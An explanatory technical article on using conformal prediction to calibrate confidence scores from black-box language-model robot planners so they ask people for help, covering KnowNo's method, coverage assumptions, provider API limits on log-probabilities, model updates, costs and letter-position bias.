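# Confidence scores for conformal calibration of black-box language-model planners

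## How a confidence score decides when a robot asks for help

Some robots use a large language model as a planner. The model reads an instruction in ordinary language and a description of the scene, then writes the robot's next action. A wrong plan usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so a robot that hands doubtful cases to a person needs a way to identify them that doesn't rely on the wording. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 1999, provides one. It takes a confidence score for each candidate action, which measures how strongly the planner favours that action, and turns the scores into a rule for when to act and when to ask. The method limits how often the rule leaves out the correct action.

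A confidence score is harder to get when a company owns the planner and users can reach it only through an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. The rule for when the robot asks for help is the same wherever the score comes from.

### A plastic bowl and a metal bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a framework that decides when a planner should act alone. The paper uses the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave." The instruction is clear if there is only one bowl, but ambiguous if there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, and choosing the metal bowl could wreck the microwave or start a fire.

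The planner first receives a text with the objects on the counter, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. It proposes four next steps that differ in meaning, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. A second query asks the model which option is correct, and the probability the model gives to each option's letter is that option's confidence score. KnowNo keeps the options whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot shows the remaining options to a person, who picks the correct one or, if it is not among them, stops the robot.

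Suppose the plastic bowl scores .55, the metal bowl .35, and the other three options .06, .03 and .01. A threshold of .30 leaves both bowls, so the robot asks which one. A threshold of .50 leaves only the plastic bowl, so the robot goes ahead. The planner's output is the same in both cases. An engineer could choose a threshold by intuition, but would not know how often the robot will act wrongly.

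### Setting the threshold

KnowNo sets the threshold by split conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) calls the most widely used version of conformal prediction. It is called "split" because the examples used to set the threshold must be separate from any used to build the score.

1. Gather N example tasks with known correct actions. These are the calibration set. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took them about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks.
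2. Run the planner on each example and record f, the confidence score of the *correct* action, whether or not the planner ranked that action first. The nonconformity score is s = 1 − f. It is large where the planner gave the correct action little weight.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate ε. Sort the N nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q̂.
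4. For a new task, keep every action whose confidence score is at least 1 − q̂. The actions that remain are the prediction set.

The probability that the prediction set contains the correct action, its coverage, is then at least 1 − ε.

Nine calibration tasks are enough to see the machinery work.

| Calibration task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score of the correct action | .95 | .90 | .85 | .80 | .70 | .60 | .50 | .30 | .10 |
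| Nonconformity score | .05 | .10 | .15 | .20 | .30 | .40 | .50 | .70 | .90 |

With ε = 0.2, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth-smallest nonconformity score is .70, so the threshold is 1 − .70 = .30. In the two-bowl task, the options score .55, .35, .06, .03 and .01. Two of them meet the threshold, so the robot asks for help.

The guarantee comes from ranking the nonconformity score of the new task's correct action, which the robot does not know, together with the nine known scores. If nothing distinguishes the new task from the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The correct action falls outside the set only if its score is larger than the eighth-smallest of the nine, which means that it ranks ninth or tenth, and the chance of that is 2 in 10. The formula includes the "+ 1" because the new task is also ranked. When no two scores tie, coverage also cannot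 exceed 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1), so with 400 examples it lies within about a quarter of a percentage point of the target.

Changing ε while leaving everything else alone shows what the user is choosing:

| ε | Rank | Threshold | Options kept for the bowl task | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | none | 5 | asks |
| 0.1 | 9 | .10 | 2 | asks |
| 0.2 | 8 | .30 | 2 | asks |
| 0.3 | 7 | .50 | 1 | acts |
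| 0.4 | 6 | .60 | 0 | asks |

At ε = 0.05, the formula calls for the tenth-smallest score, but there are only nine examples, so every option stays in every set and the robot always asks. A target of 95% needs at least 19 examples. At ε = 0.4, no option reaches .60, so the set is empty and the person has nothing to choose from and can only stop the robot. Accepting more errors therefore does not always reduce interruptions.

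### What the guarantee assumes

The rank argument assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering (Laplante, 2026, *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*). Drawing calibration tasks and new tasks independently from the same source is enough. Calibrating in a tidy demonstration kitchen and then working in a cluttered one does not ensure exchangeability, because the new tasks may rank systematically lower. Changing the planner between calibration and use creates the same problem.

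The coverage guarantee holds for any score, even one that is not a probability or carries no information about which option is correct. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with a score that is random noise. Suppose each of five options gets a random number between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.2 and a large calibration set. The threshold is then about 0.20, so each option has an 80% chance of staying in the set, and the set includes the correct option 80% of the time, as guaranteed. But the average set holds four of the five options, and the robot acts without asking for help in fewer than one task in a hundred. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score function "the single most important decision" in applying the method, because a poor one gives sets too large to be useful.

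To get from coverage to a guarantee on task completion, Ren and colleagues assume that the person helping the robot picks the correct action whenever it is in the set. The robot then fails only when the correct action is missing, so its task completion rate is at least 1 − ε. A hurried or careless helper can lower the completion rate without affecting coverage. So can a clumsy arm, or an object detector that misses the metal bowl, since the planner works from a text description of the scene. In trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where the target was 85%, KnowNo had the right plan in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks. Ren and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the robot's low-level movements, which succeeded about 86% of the time.

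Coverage is also an average over tasks. If clear and ambiguous instructions were equally common, a robot that covered 100% of the clear ones and 70% of the ambiguous ones would have 85% coverage. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a similar warning about a method with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and no women. For rich enough inputs, no method can guarantee both useful sets and the same coverage for every individual input without further assumptions about the data. This is a weakness for a robot, because it most needs to ask for help when instructions are ambiguous.

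Finally, the method above assumes that each task has one correct action. If someone asks for a cola and both a Coke and a Pepsi are on the counter, either will do. KnowNo then calibrates on the acceptable action with the highest score, so the guarantee covers only that action being in the set. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the same quantile formula to a vision-language model that checks a robot's proposed behaviour. Its nonconformity score penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option, so the robot asks about all the plausible choices instead of guessing a preference that the user never stated. This stricter definition leads to fewer wrong guesses but more questions.

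### Only the ranking across tasks matters

The calibration step uses the scores only to put tasks in order, so squaring every score does not change which options stay in. The nine calibration scores become .9025, .81, .7225, .64, .49, .36, .25, .09 and .01. The eighth-smallest nonconformity score is now .91, and the threshold is .09. The bowl task's scores become .3025, .1225, .0036, .0009 and .0001, and the same two options stay in.

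Applying any strictly increasing function g to every score, both in calibration and in use, leaves every prediction set unchanged. The calibration tasks keep their order, so the same task sits at the chosen rank and the threshold moves from t to g(t). An option's new score g(f) reaches g(t) exactly when f reaches t. Log probabilities therefore work as well as probabilities, and inflating all of a planner's scores along one fixed, strictly increasing curve doesn't change its prediction sets.

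The result requires a strictly increasing transformation. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) states it for any transformation that never decreases, which is slightly too broad because such a transformation can make different scores equal. If every score in the example is rounded down to 0 or .5, seven calibration tasks score .5 and two score 0. The eighth-smallest nonconformity score is then 1, so the threshold drops to 0 and all five options stay in the set. Coverage holds, but the robot can no longer distinguish the metal bowl, at .35, from an option at .01. A score that can take only a few values can cause the same problem.

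A change that reorders scores across tasks can alter the robot's decision, even if it keeps the options within each task in the same order. Suppose an engineer divides each score by the highest score in its own task, so that the top action always gets 1. Scores within a task add up to 1, so in the seven calibration tasks where the correct action had .50 or more, no other action scored higher, and the correct action now gets 1. If the highest-scoring action in the eighth task was a wrong one at .40, the correct action goes from .30 to .30/.40 = .75. If the highest in the ninth was a wrong one at .80, the correct action goes from .10 to .125. The threshold is now .75. The plastic bowl scores 1 and the metal bowl .35/.55, or about .64, so only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts instead of asking for help.

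Both versions carry the same 80% guarantee, and in both the planner prefers the plastic bowl. They differ in which tasks count as hard. In the original scores, the metal bowl's .35 was higher than the scores the planner had given to some actions that turned out to be correct. After the division, the metal bowl's score is lower than all but one of the scores for those correct actions. So overconfidence does no harm if it is the same on every task. If the planner is overconfident about ambiguous instructions and cautious about clear ones, its scores rank the tasks' difficulty incorrectly and the robot asks for help on the wrong ones.

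Scores can also be reordered deliberately. Laplante rescales the nonconformity score with a different increasing curve for each input, so that the scores have roughly the same distribution whatever the input. He proves that, for independent draws, coverage is equal across inputs exactly when the score's distribution does not depend on the input. In a robot, this correction would aim to make coverage more similar for ambiguous and clear instructions. It depends on estimating the curves well, which takes data that the robot's owner may not have.

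### One calibration set for many tasks

The basic guarantee averages over the random draw of both the new task and the calibration set. But a robot's owner normally calibrates once and then runs the robot for months, and that one calibration set may be unlucky. With nine examples and ε = 0.2, roughly one calibration set in five gives a threshold with true coverage below 70%. With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, about half of all calibration sets give coverage below 85%, though seldom by more than four points.

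Ren and colleagues deal with this by calibrating at a stricter error rate ε̂ than the one they want, using a result of Vovk. Let v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage on later tasks is at least the δ-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − v and v. They used N = 400 and δ = 0.01, so the owner has a 99% chance of getting a threshold that meets the target coverage.

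For a target coverage of 85%, the largest v that works is 44, which corresponds to ε̂ of about 0.110 (anything from 44/401 up to, but not including, 45/401). The threshold then comes from the 357th-smallest nonconformity score, whereas plain calibration at ε = 0.15 would use the 341st. The 357th-smallest nonconformity score belongs to the 44th-lowest confidence score, so coverage drops below 85% only if 43 or fewer of the 400 calibration scores come from the lowest 15% of the confidence score distribution, where one would expect 60. The chance of that is just under 1%, and using the 45th-lowest score would raise it above 1%.

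The owner pays for this in questions. Average coverage rises to about 89%, the threshold is lower, and more options survive in each set.

### Tasks with several steps

Sorting three items into two plates takes several decisions, which are not exchangeable because what the robot sees at the second step depends on what it did at the first. KnowNo therefore treats the whole task as a single example. For each calibration task, the planner scores the correct action at every step, and the lowest of these becomes the task's score. A three-step task whose correct actions scored .90, .40 and .80 gets a score of .40. The rest of the procedure is unchanged and yields one threshold, which the robot applies at every step.

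This works because the lowest score in a sequence of correct actions reaches the threshold exactly when every action's score does. The robot can therefore build its sets one step at a time, without seeing the future, and still have 1 − ε coverage for the entire task. The calibration sequences record what the planner sees after correct earlier actions, which matches what it sees in use as long as the robot has acted correctly or a reliable helper has chosen for it. The first time a set misses the correct action already counts as a failure, so any mismatch after that doesn't affect the coverage guarantee.

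In 50 trials of the sorting task with a robot arm, Ren and colleagues report a correct plan in 76%, against a target of 75%. The robot asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, use the same lowest-score rule and identify frequent questions as the rule's main practical drawback, especially at high target levels. Longer tasks make the questions more frequent. If the steps of a five-step task were independent and equally hard, 85% coverage for the whole task would require about 97% at each step, and a threshold low enough for that lets in many wrong options. Wang and colleagues retrain the planner so that fewer wrong options clear the threshold, which requires access to the model's weights.

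## What model providers let users see

Most people who build a robot on a commercial model cannot retrain the model. They send text or images to a company's server and get text back, sometimes with a few probabilities. The confidence scores they can compute depend on what the company returns and which settings it lets them change.

### Four levels of access

With open weights, the engineer runs the model on their own hardware and can read the probability it assigns to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary at each position in a text. Every option's letter therefore gets a probability, however small. The engineer can also score an action the planner never proposed by feeding it in and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The model stays the same until its owner changes it.

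Some APIs return log-probabilities for the chosen token and a short list of the most likely alternatives. That is usually enough to compute KnowNo's score, which needs only the probabilities of five letters. For instance, a log-probability of −0.60 for the plastic bowl's letter is a probability of about .55. The API gives no probability for a letter missing from the list, so the engineer needs a rule for that case.

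Other APIs return only text but let the user set the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. The engineer can send the same query many times and use how often each answer appears as its score. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the plastic bowl's .55 becomes about .70 and the metal bowl's .35 becomes about .29. The rescaling differs between tasks, so changing the temperature can reorder scores across tasks, and a threshold set at one temperature can't be reused at another. The top_p setting drops the least likely tokens. At top_p = 0.9, the three options other than the bowls never appear, however many times the engineer sends the query.

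At the most restricted level, the API returns only text and fixes these settings. Answers can still differ between calls, so counting how often each answer appears works, but the engineer cannot control how much the answers vary. Stated confidence, and self-evaluation with a written yes or no, work at all four levels because they need only text.

Providers' fine-tuning services used to partly make up for users' lack of access to model weights. OpenAI closed its service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

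### OpenAI and Anthropic models in November 2026

Many current models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the answer. OpenAI's API has a "reasoning effort" setting that controls how much of this a model does, and some models allow "none". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top_p and log-probabilities from a request unless the effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" level, so they never return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the same rule for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, and warns that the older GPT-5 models return an error if a request includes any of the three.

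Anthropic's API appears to have no setting for log-probabilities. *API Coverage*, a developer's inventory of the Messages API's parameters, lists temperature, top_p and top_k but nothing that returns token probabilities. Anthropic is also withdrawing the sampling settings. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets temperature can fail with Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026.

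| Model family | Log-probabilities | Temperature | Reasoning can be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | not stated in release entry | not stated in release entry | not stated in release entry |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | fixed | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off; number of alternatives not stated | only with reasoning off | yes |
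| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 | only with reasoning off | only with reasoning off | yes |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | no | fixed | no |
| GPT-4.1 | yes, up to 20 alternatives | adjustable | has no reasoning stage |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | no setting found | not stated in release notes | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no setting found | not stated in release notes | only the reasoning before the first step |
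| Claude Haiku 5.5 | no setting found | can cause an error | on by default |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no setting found | no effect | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | no setting found | adjustable, but not together with top_p | yes |

Some of these entries rest on weaker evidence than others. OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 implies but does not state outright that Terra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna accept requests for log-probabilities when reasoning is off. The figure of 20 alternatives comes from the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, in which a developer reported a working request to GPT-4.1 nano. The entry for Sonnet 5 comes from the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The limit on combining temperature with top_p comes from AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents Amazon's hosted version of the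 Claude models.

An API can accept a setting without applying it. OpenRouter accepts a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 but ignores it without returning an error. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer who surveyed OpenAI's API found that GPT-5.1 accepted a request for alternative tokens but returned none because a second setting was missing. Default settings also differ between releases. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer reports that a request that set a temperature but no reasoning effort worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.5.

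Log-probabilities and temperature control are not always available together. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer found by trial that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted a temperature setting but did not support log-probabilities, while GPT-5 nano accepted only the default temperature of 1.

Access to a model's log-probabilities can depend on which interface an engineer uses. In the thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for log-probabilities through an endpoint that mimics OpenAI's API, and the request failed. A reply confirmed that the endpoint did not support them yet. This does not establish what Google's own API returns, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model. An engineer can check any provider by sending the same ambiguous instruction with and without each setting and comparing the replies.

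### Whether GPT-4 gives probabilities

Papers describe access to GPT-4 differently depending on the date and on what they mean by "access". *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes it as a model without access to logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reports conformal results with a release of GPT-4 Turbo.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 through a chat interface that returned only text. OpenAI says its older Completions interface can return the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position, but GPT-4 was not available through it. By early January 2024, developers were also requesting log-probabilities through the chat interface, which made a score like KnowNo's possible with GPT-4 Turbo. The chat interface still returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. The 2025 description is therefore accurate if "logits"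 means the scores for the whole vocabulary, but out of date if it means that GPT-4 offers no probabilities at all.

### What hidden reasoning does to a probability

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write. For an instruction x, a possible chain of reasoning r and an answer a,

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r),

where the sum runs over every chain the model could have written. A log-probability attached to the final answer gives only P(a | x, r), for the one chain that the model wrote on that call. The provider may hide that chain or show only a summary. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, leaves out its reasoning text by default and returns a summary on request.

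Suppose half of a robot's tasks are clear and half are ambiguous, like the two bowls. The model's reasoning always leads to the correct action on a clear task, but leads to the wrong bowl on 40% of ambiguous ones. Once the reasoning reaches a conclusion, the answer almost always follows it, so the favoured option always scores .98 and the runner-up .01. In the calibration set, the correct action scores .98 on about 80% of tasks and .01 on the other 20%.

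- At ε = 0.1, the threshold has to drop to .01. Two options survive on every task, and the robot always asks.
- At ε = 0.25, the threshold is .98. One option survives on every task, so the robot never asks and is wrong on one task in five.

Coverage meets its target in both cases because the model draws its reasoning the same way during calibration and in use. But no choice of ε makes the robot ask only about the ambiguous tasks, since they get the same scores as the clear ones. Repeated queries would distinguish them, because each call draws a new chain of reasoning, so the answers would split about 60 to 40 on the ambiguous tasks and agree on the clear ones. The frequency of each answer across these calls estimates P(a | x), which a single log-probability cannot do.

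OpenAI's models return log-probabilities only when reasoning is off, so an engineer has to choose between a planner that reasons and one that gives a probability for its answer. For GPT-5.2 at reasoning effort "none", OpenAI advises telling the model to outline its steps before answering. The engineer can record the outline because it is ordinary text, but the probability of the final answer letter still depends on that particular outline. Asking for the letter first, as KnowNo's second query does, avoids this dependence, but the score then loses any benefit from reasoning.

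### When the model changes

A threshold applies only to the version of the model that produced the calibration scores. Suppose the provider replaces the planner with a version whose scores are the squares of the old ones. Recalibrating would restore the same prediction sets, but keeping the old threshold would not. In the nine-task example, the correct action reached the threshold of .30 on eight tasks before squaring but on only six after. In the bowl task, only the plastic bowl still clears .30, so a robot that used to ask which bowl to use now uses the plastic one without asking. The robot would ask for help less often, but nothing in its behaviour would look like a fault.

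Providers change models without renaming them. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists three updates between August and November 2026 to "chat-latest", a name that always points to a recent ChatGPT model. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models encoded images and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. The fix was a reason to recalibrate planners that work from camera images, though it may have changed nothing for planners that work from text descriptions.

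Pinning a version means calling the model by a dated name, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, so that a later release does not replace it. OpenAI offers dated names for models up to GPT-5.5, but lists GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models only under undated ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the default version as "gpt-6-astra", and its *GPT-5.6 Sol* also gives an undated default. To detect changes in a model with an undated name, an engineer has to rerun a fixed set of tasks periodically and compare the scores with the original ones.

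Pinning also lasts only as long as the provider keeps the model running. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Anthropic gave two months' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The January shutdown matters most here because GPT-4.1 returns log-probabilities and has no reasoning setting to adjust. OpenAI suggests replacing it with GPT-6 Luna, which under its rules can return log-probabilities only with reasoning off.

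The work needed to recalibrate depends on where the options come from. If the robot chooses from a fixed list of actions, the old labels still apply and the engineer only has to run the new model on the old tasks. In KnowNo, the planner generates the options, so a new version produces different ones and a person has to label the whole calibration set again.

### What one decision costs

The scores also differ in how many calls they need. The example prompt has 2,000 tokens and contains the instruction, the scene and some worked examples. In every method below, the planner first uses 100 tokens to propose its options. Each later query repeats the prompt with the options added, for a total of 2,100 tokens. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and it can run with or without reasoning. The last column includes an assumed 500 reasoning tokens per call,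 which OpenAI charges as output.

| Score | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost, reasoning off | Cost, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered-option probability | 2 | 4,100 | 101 | 0.9 cents | not available |
| Stated confidence, one reply for all options | 2 | 4,100 | 140 | 1.0 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Self-evaluation, one query per option | 6 | 12,500 | 105 | 2.6 cents | 5.6 cents |
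| Sampling frequency, 20 samples | 21 | 44,000 | 120 | 8.9 cents | 19.4 cents |

Twenty samples is an example, and the cost of sampling grows almost in proportion to the number of samples. Prompt caching lowers this cost by letting the provider reuse work on text it has just processed. At GPT-6 Sol's cached rate of $0.20 per million tokens, the input for the 20 samples drops from 8.4 cents to a little over 1 cent, before any charge for writing to the cache. Caching doesn't lower the cost of the reasoning tokens, which make up more than half the cost of sampling with reasoning on.

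Cost depends on the model as much as on the method. At the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6 Sol, so 20 samples with reasoning would cost about 78 cents per decision if it used the same number of tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, at twice GPT-6 Sol's rates, would cost about 39 cents. With GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI lists at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, the 20 samples would cost under half a cent without reasoning and about one cent with it.

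Calibrating on 400 single-step tasks multiplies these figures by 400. On GPT-6 Sol, that is under $4 for lettered options and about $78 for 20 samples with reasoning. The same sampling on GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $311. OpenAI takes 40% off for requests that can wait up to eight hours, so calibration runs can use the discount but a working robot cannot.

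## Probabilities of lettered options

An engineer who can get log-probabilities can score all of a planner's options with one short multiple-choice query, as KnowNo does.

### From an instruction to five scores

In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tasks for a mobile robot, the first prompt describes the room, which has a counter, two closed drawers and three bins. Four worked examples follow, each with the objects on the counter, an instruction and four lettered actions. In one, the instruction is to put "that drink" in the top drawer, and each action puts either an orange soda or a Pepsi in one of the two drawers. The prompt ends with a new scene and instruction, and the model continues the pattern by writing four actions of its own.

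After a program adds the fifth option and shuffles the list, the model receives the second prompt, which describes the room and the scene again, leaves out the worked examples, and contains an instruction to answer with a single letter. The program ignores the letter the model prints and reads only the probabilities of A to E as the next token.

For the instruction "Put the Coke in the drawer please", the model's four options were to pick up the Coke, put it in the top drawer, put it in the bottom drawer, or pick up the Pepsi. The room has a top and a middle drawer, so one option uses a drawer that doesn't exist and none uses the middle drawer. Letter probabilities can only rank the listed options, so they can't give the middle drawer any probability.

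The five letters rarely take all of the probability, because the model might also begin its reply with "The" or a bracket. Khan, L and Misri (2026) found in *Bits or permutations?* that the answer letters took 79% of the next-token probability in Qwen3-0.6B and 73% in Qwen3-1.7B, two small models from 2025. KnowNo normalises the scores by dividing each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. If the raw values for the two-bowl task are .44, .28, .048, .024 and .008, they add up to .80, and dividing by .80 gives .55, .35, .06, .03 and .01.

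Normalising can change the order of scores from different tasks because the divisor differs between tasks. If the letters in a task total .50, an option with a raw probability of .40 gets a normalised score of .80 and moves above the plastic bowl.

Ren and colleagues chose these scores partly because, if the normalised probabilities equal the true chances that each option is correct, keeping every option above a threshold gives the smallest average set of any method with the same coverage. The smallest average set may not lead to the fewest questions, though. Instruction-tuning PaLM 2-L, the 2023 Google model used in most of their experiments, cut the average set on the kitchen tasks from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the help rate stayed at 0.67. The tuning mostly shortened sets of three or four options, and a robot with two options left still has to ask.

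*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses the same problem by changing how the letter probabilities are turned into a set. It tests Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question. With RAPS, a common rule that adds options from the most probable down, 78% of sets held more than one option. A rule that aims only for one-option sets reduced this to 54%. Both rules had 95% coverage, and their average set sizes were 2.60 and 2.63. These figures imply that the second rule returned either one option or all four. A robot using it would ask for help less often, but its questions would not rule out any options.

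### Scoring the whole sentence

A language model also assigns a probability to any full sentence, so an engineer could skip the letters and score the text of each action. For an action y made of k tokens, the probability is

p(y) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token k | all earlier tokens).

A sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so it falls as the sentence grows. If every token has a probability of .8, a 5-token action scores .33 and a 10-token action scores .11.

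Paraphrases cause a separate problem because they split an action's probability among several sentences. The model might give .2 to "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", .2 to "open the microwave and put the plastic bowl inside", and .3 to the one sentence it would use for the metal bowl. The metal bowl then has the most probable sentence even though the plastic bowl has more probability in total.

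Lettered options avoid the length penalty because every letter is one token, and they avoid splitting probability among wordings because each letter stands for a meaning. The second advantage requires the first prompt to produce actions that differ in meaning. If the list contained the plastic bowl twice, its probability of .55 might divide into .28 and .27. At a threshold of .30, only the metal bowl would remain, at .35, and the robot would put it in the microwave without asking.

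Ren and colleagues compared the scores in a simulation where a robot arm moves coloured blocks and bowls. Some instructions were vague about an object's attributes ("receptacle" for a bowl), others about position ("next to the green bowl") or number ("a few blocks"). For the sentence scores, PaLM 2-L wrote the options as usual, and the program then computed each one's probability as a continuation of "I will". One version used the raw product p(y). The other used perplexity, exp(−(1/k) log p(y)), which corrects for length by averaging over tokens. A lower perplexity means the model gives the sentence a higher probability per token.

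The target was ε = 0.15. Each cell gives the average set size, then the help rate.

| Ambiguity | Variance in option length | Letters | Raw sentence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.52 | 1.18, 0.18 | 1.33, 0.32 | 1.35, 0.36 |
| Spatial | 2.81 | 2.23, 0.69 | 2.50, 0.82 | 2.67, 0.88 |
| Numeric | 8.51 | 2.17, 0.79 | 4.06, 1.00 | 4.06, 1.00 |

Letter probabilities gave smaller prediction sets and fewer questions than either sentence score in every setting. On numeric instructions, both sentence scores kept about four of the five options, and the robot asked every time. The gap was widest where the options varied most in length, which fits the length explanation, but three settings that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for a trend.

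Perplexity, which adjusts for length, did no better than the raw product, so length was probably not the whole problem. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format itself produces more accurate confidence. One plausible reason is that the model sees all the options before it assigns a probability to any letter, whereas the prompt for the sentence scores never lists the alternatives. That prompt also contained worked examples, which the letter prompt did not, so the two methods differed in more than the score.

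Averaging over tokens also distorts scores. Suppose two actions each have one key word, with probability .6 in the first and .3 in the second, and every other token has probability .95. If the first action has 8 tokens and the second has 20, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is .897 for both. The extra predictable tokens in the longer action raise its average enough to offset a key word that is half as likely.

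### Models that favour certain letters

Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003, 2022), which favoured the letters D and E over A and B. The planner still had a correct plan in 87% of cases, the same as with PaLM 2-L and above the 85% target. But the average set grew from 2.22 to 2.50 options, and the help rate rose from 0.67 to 0.86. Letter bias probably doesn't account for the whole rise, because the two models differ in other ways.

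Shuffling spreads this bias evenly over many tasks but doesn't remove it from any one of them. Suppose a model halves the weight of A and B and doubles the weight of D and E. If the shuffle puts the plastic bowl at A and the metal bowl at E, the plastic bowl's .55 becomes .26 and the metal bowl's .35 becomes .66. With the two swapped, the plastic bowl gets .81 and the metal bowl .13. When correct actions get low scores like the .26, calibration lowers the threshold until enough of them clear it, which also lets through wrong options that landed on a favoured letter.

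Shuffling is still worthwhile because models also have positional biases when they write options. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that when models write multiple-choice questions, Llama models tend to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tend to put it at B, and almost all of them underuse D. Without shuffling, "an option not listed here" would also always be E, so the letter alone would hint at the answer.

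Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much position bias remains in newer models. They moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to A, then B, C and D, and recorded the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions in percentage points. All of these models ran without a built-in reasoning mode.

| Model | Letter only | Letter only, after five worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning first |
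|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (2025) | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The "letter only" column is closest to KnowNo's second query, and it is also the setting where GPT-5.2 can return log-probabilities. GPT-5.2's gap there is small, at 3.6 points. Larger models tend to have smaller gaps, but Qwen3-235B had a larger one than Qwen3-32B. Worked examples made the bias much worse in Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-V3.2, possibly because the correct letters in the examples were unevenly distributed. This is a reason to leave worked examples out of the second prompt, as KnowNo does. Models with a reasoning mode showed almost no bias, but providers that hide the reasoning also tend to withhold the probabilities.

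With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap also varied by language, from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese. A threshold calibrated on English instructions is therefore a poor guide for instructions in Chinese.

An accuracy gap also understates the problem for conformal prediction, because it reflects only the cases where the bias changes the top answer. A robot's decision can change even when the top answer stays the same, if a runner-up crosses the threshold.

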